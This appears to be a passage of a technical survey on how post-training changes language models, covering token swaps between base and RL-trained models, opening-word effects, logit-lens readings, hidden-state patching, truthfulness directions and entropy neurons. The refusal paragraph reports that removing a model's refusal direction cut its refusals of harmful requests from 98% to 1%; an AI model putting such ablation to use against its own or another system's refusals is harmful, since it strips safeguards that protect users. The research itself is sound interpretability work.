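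Learning new facts does not have to cause this damage. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, using equal numbers of known and unknown facts. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. When they added a penalty for moving away from a copy of the model saved after one epoch on known facts, accuracy fell by only about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts.

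Experiments with invented facts suggest that the forgetting happens because new facts interfere with similar ones already stored. Facts about made-up places with realistic names damaged what the model knew about real places, but even a million facts about random strings of characters did almost no harm. If the model had run out of capacity or had learned to guess, the random strings should have done damage too.

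Developers can also remove unknown facts from the training data. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) rewrote 3,468 responses to keep only claims that the original model, Qwen3-4B-Base, could consistently recall. When the model fine-tuned on these responses wrote short biographies, evidence supported 56.2% of its claims, compared with 36.0% after fine-tuning on the unedited responses. But much of the improvement came from answering less often. The model declined to write 252 of the 500 biographies, up from 4, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561.

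## Locating the change in tokens and layers

If a trained model still beats the sharpened original, training did more than sharpen, but the scores do not show where the model changed. To find out, researchers compare the two models token by token and layer by layer. Observing the differences can only suggest which tokens or internal states produce the gain. Researchers can show it by copying a token or internal state from one model into the other and checking whether the answers change.

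### Borrowing the trained model's tokens

Zhang and colleagues intervened on tokens in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the study in which power sampling recovered little of the gain on competition problems. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and its GRPO-trained version on the same 120 AIME problems, and generated each response as follows:

1. Both models read the same text and compute probabilities for the next token.
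2. If they have the same most probable token, the program samples the next token from the original model at T = 0.6.
3. If their most probable tokens differ, the program uses the trained model's.
4. Both models read the extended text, and the process repeats.

Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model. As mentioned earlier, about 4% of the tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the same procedure recovered 86.5% to 106.6% of the gain for three pairs of models.

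The responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so the four percent that were borrowed came to about 250 tokens per response. A choice between two tokens can carry one bit of information, and specifying one of the 1,000 possible AIME answers takes only about ten bits. The borrowed tokens could therefore carry far more information than the answer itself. They also changed what the original model wrote next. Its responses became almost twice as long as usual, close to the trained model's average of 6,504 tokens.

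*Sparse but Critical* (2026) also ran the swap in reverse. It compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, and swapped tokens wherever the models' probabilities differed by more than a set threshold. Replacing 3.9% of the original model's tokens with those of the first version, SimpleRL, raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to over 25%, the trained model's level. Replacing 5% of the trained model's tokens with the original's lowered its accuracy to about 8%. The second version, trained with DAPO, had gained more accuracy and needed more swaps, 7.8% of tokens in one direction and 10.1% in the other.

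The reverse swap shows that the trained model depends on these choices, but mixing two models may also do harm in itself. On AIME 2025, the swap lowered SimpleRL's score to below 4%, which is worse than the original model's 5.3%.

The percentage of swapped tokens depends on the rule for choosing them. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares several rules, including one that swaps tokens where the original model's entropy is high and another that swaps tokens that training made much less probable. The training method matters too. In *Sparse but Critical*, supervised fine-tuning of the same 32B model changed far more positions than reinforcement learning did.

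### Why a few changed tokens can still matter

The original model already ranked most of the trained model's preferred tokens highly. Where the two models clearly differed, *Sparse but Critical* found that the trained model's top token was among the original's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern across several model families and concludes that reinforcement learning selects among existing options instead of adding capability.

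That conclusion is stronger than the token ranks support. SimpleRL's gain took about 38 token swaps per response. If the original model gave each of those tokens a probability of 25%, its chance of choosing all 38 would be about one in 10²³. Other combinations of tokens may also lead to the right answer, so the real chance of success is higher. But a solution can consist entirely of plausible tokens and still be too unlikely to find with any realistic amount of sampling.

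### Commitment or a different choice

Replacing a token removes the original model's random sampling at that point and substitutes a different token for its most likely one. Suppose the original model gives "So" a probability of 50%, "Wait" 30% and a new heading 20%, while the trained model's most likely token is "Wait". Always writing "So" would remove the randomness but keep the original model's most likely token.

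As a control, Zhang and colleagues ran both models as before, but wherever the top tokens differed, the program wrote the original model's top token. Every response in the main experiment had begun with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, so the control began with it too. The researchers also tested the opening word alone.

| How the original model generated its response | Accuracy | Share of the gain |
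|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 10.0% | 0% |
| Starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| "Alright", then its own top token where the models disagreed | 14.7% | 51% |
| "Alright", then the trained model's top token where they disagreed | 18.4% | 90.5% |

After the opening word, the trained model's tokens added 5.2 points, while the original model's top tokens added 1.5. Most of the later gain therefore came from choosing different tokens rather than from choosing the original model's top tokens more often. The comparison is approximate because the two texts diverge after the first different token, and the models may then disagree in different places.

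The control rules out sharpening each token separately but not sharpening whole responses. Sharpening whole responses can change the most likely next token, as in the two-token example in the first section, so an evaluator also needs power sampling or a similar control.

The shares in the table depend on the order in which Zhang and colleagues added the changes, so they don't measure independent causes. The opening word accounts for 35% of the gain and the later tokens for another 56%, but these add up to about 90.5% only because the later tokens were measured with the opening word already in place. If a model can solve a problem only by both starting to reason in words and later checking its result, whichever change the evaluator adds second gets all the credit. The later tokens might have contributed more or less without "Alright" as the opening word.

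### What an opening word can show

Supplying an opening word is a useful test because the original model writes everything after it. If the model then solves a problem, it must already have had what it needed, so its success doesn't require new knowledge.

Part of the improvement may come from fixing the format. In 43% of the responses with borrowed tokens, "Alright" replaced the word "Assistant", which suggests that the original model was about to continue the chat template instead of answering. A better prompt might have fixed this too. The 35% figure is also uncertain. Starting responses with "Alright, I" raised accuracy only to 11.6%, which accounts for 17% of the gain. The original model's score also varied from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs.

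*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) explains how one word can have such an effect. Starting a response with a blank line and "Okay" made a base model competitive with its reinforcement-learning version on mathematics and code, while starting with "Answer" led to a short answer. The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" in data from a late stage of pretraining, and the model trained on the edited data also reasoned when its response started with "Chicken". The opening word seems to trigger the kind of text that followed it in training, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to start with it.

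### Inserting "Wait" by rule

Some borrowed tokens prompt the model to check its work. One AIME problem is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The solutions form two families, with 51 and 67 pairs, and both include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. The original model failed in all 16 attempts on its own. In one response with borrowed tokens, it counted 118 pairs and would probably have started a new section, but the trained model supplied the token "Wait" instead. The original model then wrote most of the check itself, found the overlap and answered 117.

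Inserting such words by a simple rule did not improve accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues forced "Wait" whenever the original model started a new heading straight after a formula, accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. Forcing the prefix "Re", as in "Re-examining", lowered it to 4.3%, and using both rules lowered it to 2.3%. Making "Re" more likely without forcing it gave about 8.5%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

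Choosing the right token for each position is the hard part. A small classifier could use the original model's probabilities to find the positions where training changed those probabilities most, with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98. But neither power sampling at such positions nor inserting fixed words at similar ones helped.

It is also unclear which of the roughly 250 borrowed tokens matter. Zhang and colleagues classified 9,099 replacements in successful responses to problems that the original model had failed 16 times. About three quarters were changes to ordinary words, such as paraphrases, and only 2.6% were opening words, pauses or the prefix "Re". Many of the rest may have had no effect. An evaluator could test this by removing one kind of replacement at a time.

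### Combining the models keeps more coverage

Borrowing tokens also avoided much of the narrowing that often follows reinforcement learning. The table shows pass@k on the 120 AIME problems.

| Model and number of tries | Original | Trained | Original with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, k = 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, k = 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, k = 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |
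| Qwen3-8B, k = 256 | 68.3% | 66.8% | 72.5% |

For Qwen3-4B at k = 256, the lead over the trained model is 6.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0). The lead over the original model is about as large, but its interval just includes zero.

Zhang and colleagues also mixed whole responses, taking each from the trained model with 92% probability and from the original otherwise. This matched token borrowing at k = 1 but reached only 61.5% at k = 256. Token borrowing can therefore keep the trained model's useful choices without its full loss of variety. But it needs both models for every token, so its higher coverage does not show that either model could solve those problems alone.

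### Reading a provisional answer from each layer

A language model normally computes next-token probabilities only from the hidden state of its last layer. The logit lens applies the same computation to the hidden state of an earlier layer, which gives a provisional prediction.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang and colleagues studied answers that models gave with at least 95% confidence. At each layer, they measured the margin between the two highest logits. In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, the margin for wrong answers stayed at or below 0.3 through layer 26, then grew past 4 in the last 15% of layers. A margin of 0.3 makes the leading token 1.35 times as probable as the next one, and a margin of 4 makes it 55 times as probable.

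They conclude that overconfidence emerges in the late layers. But they had selected answers that ended with high confidence, so the margin had to grow at some layer. Confident right answers showed the same late growth, as did the original model's rare confident errors. The leading token also settled at a similar depth in every group, between layers 27 and 29 on average. Mistral-7B may therefore reach any confident answer through this late growth, whether the answer is right or wrong.

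The evidence is correlational, so it cannot show that post-training changed the late layers or that those layers cause the errors. An earlier layer may have determined the answer in a form that the final conversion cannot decode. The paper's appendix reports much lower entropy at layer 16 in the post-trained model, which suggests that some of the change happens earlier. A stronger test would trace the same questions through both models, regardless of the models' final confidence, and then copy hidden states between them.

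Huang and colleagues also checked where the correct answer ranked when a model was confidently wrong. On TriviaQA, the correct answer's first token was often near the top, with a median rank of 6 for Mistral-7B and 5 for Qwen3-8B. On PopQA's more obscure facts, the median ranks were 42 and 16. The paper describes these correct answers as suppressed, but it would need their ranks on the same questions in the original model to show that training pushed them down.

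In a separate test, the researchers trained probes to tell right answers from wrong ones. Ten epochs of DPO changed the probes' AUROC by no more than about 0.02 at any of the four layers tested, and the AUROC stayed between 0.73 and 0.81. Information about which answers are wrong can therefore remain in a model's hidden states even as its output becomes more overconfident.

### Comparing where models store facts

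Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the internal states of original and post-trained models more directly. Their main tests used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, each with a version that had only supervised fine-tuning and a fully post-trained version.

To locate facts in a model, one study gave it pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked whether each was true. The study then reran the false statement, replacing the hidden state at one token and one layer with the state from the true statement. If this pushed the model towards "TRUE", that position helped carry the fact. Repeating the test at every token and layer produced a map of important positions.

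The maps hardly changed with post-training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between the maps of the original and fully post-trained models was at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements. These correlations may hide small differences, because Du and colleagues set the weaker half of the scale to zero. A new fact stored in the usual layers would also leave the map unchanged, so training could have added facts even though the maps are similar.

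Du and colleagues then copied hidden states between the original and post-trained models. States from the original model nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but copying in the other direction often failed. The researchers conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and develops new ones.

A model can store the same fact in a different form, so a new representation is not necessarily a new fact. Copying a state from the original model into the post-trained model can produce the right answer even if the original model lacked the fact. For example, a state copied from the word "Paris" may carry only the name of the city, while the post-trained model supplies the link to France. States copied from later tokens and layers are better evidence that the original model already held the fact.

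### Truthfulness and refusal

A model's hidden states can also differ systematically between true and false statements. Du and colleagues subtracted the average state for false statements from the average for true ones to get a truthfulness direction. They used it to classify new statements and added it to hidden states to try to change the model's answers.

The direction that separates true from false statements in the original model still worked well after post-training. In the fully post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy on six sets of statements was between 2.3 points lower and 3.8 points higher than that of the direction found in the post-trained model itself. It also changed the model's answers about as effectively. If the original model already has such a direction, a later improvement at judging statements need not mean that the model learned new facts.

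The result is less consistent in other cases. For Llama-2-13B, accuracy on a set of scientific facts was 79.0% with the post-trained model's own direction but only 62.8% with the original model's. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that post-training moved the direction for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) further from the directions for other kinds of truth. A direction that still works for simple statements after post-training may therefore fail to detect other falsehoods.

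Post-training changed the representation of refusal much more than that of simple facts. Removing the fully post-trained Llama model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the original model's direction from it only cut them to 95%. The original model's direction transferred better in a small Qwen model, where removing it cut refusals from 85% to 13%. Post-training can therefore change when a model declines to answer while leaving its representation of simple facts largely intact.

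### Entropy neurons

Entropy neurons, also called confidence neurons, can change a model's confidence in almost the same way as temperature. Before computing the logits, the model rescales its last hidden state to a standard size. Entropy neurons add a component to that state that has little direct effect on the ranking of tokens. Because the total size is fixed, the rest of the hidden state shrinks, and so do the gaps between logits. Halving every gap has the same effect as sampling at T = 2.

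If post-training mainly reduced the effect of entropy neurons, the model would become more confident while keeping the same top answers. To test this, Du and colleagues took the quarter of neurons in each model's last layer with the largest output weights, then identified as entropy neurons the ten whose direct effect was most even across all tokens. In five comparisons between original and post-trained models, eight to ten of these neurons were the same in both models, and their weights had barely changed. They conclude that entropy neurons do not explain the difference in confidence.

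The evidence is too weak for that conclusion because the comparison covered the neurons' weights but not how active they were. A neuron with the same output weights will have less effect if earlier layers activate it less. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that the same three entropy neurons stood out in GPT-2 Medium before and after ordinary fine-tuning, but fixing their activity at its average changed the model's loss much less afterwards. To test whether these neurons explain a rise in confidence, an evaluator should measure their activity in both models and swap it between them.

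### Choosing a method

The methods need different levels of access, and some cannot exclude any of the three explanations: sharpening, an access gain or new knowledge.

| Method | What it needs | What it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Forced opening word | The original model and questions with known answers | New knowledge, for problems that the original then solves reliably |
| Token replacement with the own-token control | Both models at every step, with the same tokens, and questions with known answers | Token-by-token sharpening, for the part of the gain that needs the trained model's choices |
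| Logit lens | The weights of both models and labelled facts | None of the three |
| Copying hidden states | The weights of both models and matched true and false statements | New knowledge, if the original's state carries the fact and not just a name |
| Truthfulness direction | Hidden states from both models and labelled statements | None alone, though success in the original model counts against new knowledge |
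| Entropy neurons | Weights, plus neuron activity to test their effect | None from weights alone |

An evaluator who has only the original model can start by trying several opening words, since the best one depends on the training data. Token replacement is more informative for long solutions, but it takes much more computing time. Zhang and colleagues needed more than seven hours on a graphics processor for 16 responses to each of 30 problems.

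Having the original model finish an answer that the trained model started is a poor test for short factual answers. If the trained model supplies the first token of a singer's name, that token may be enough to identify the singer, so the original model's ability to finish the name is weak evidence that it knew the fact. Repeated sampling and probes trained on other facts are more useful for these questions.
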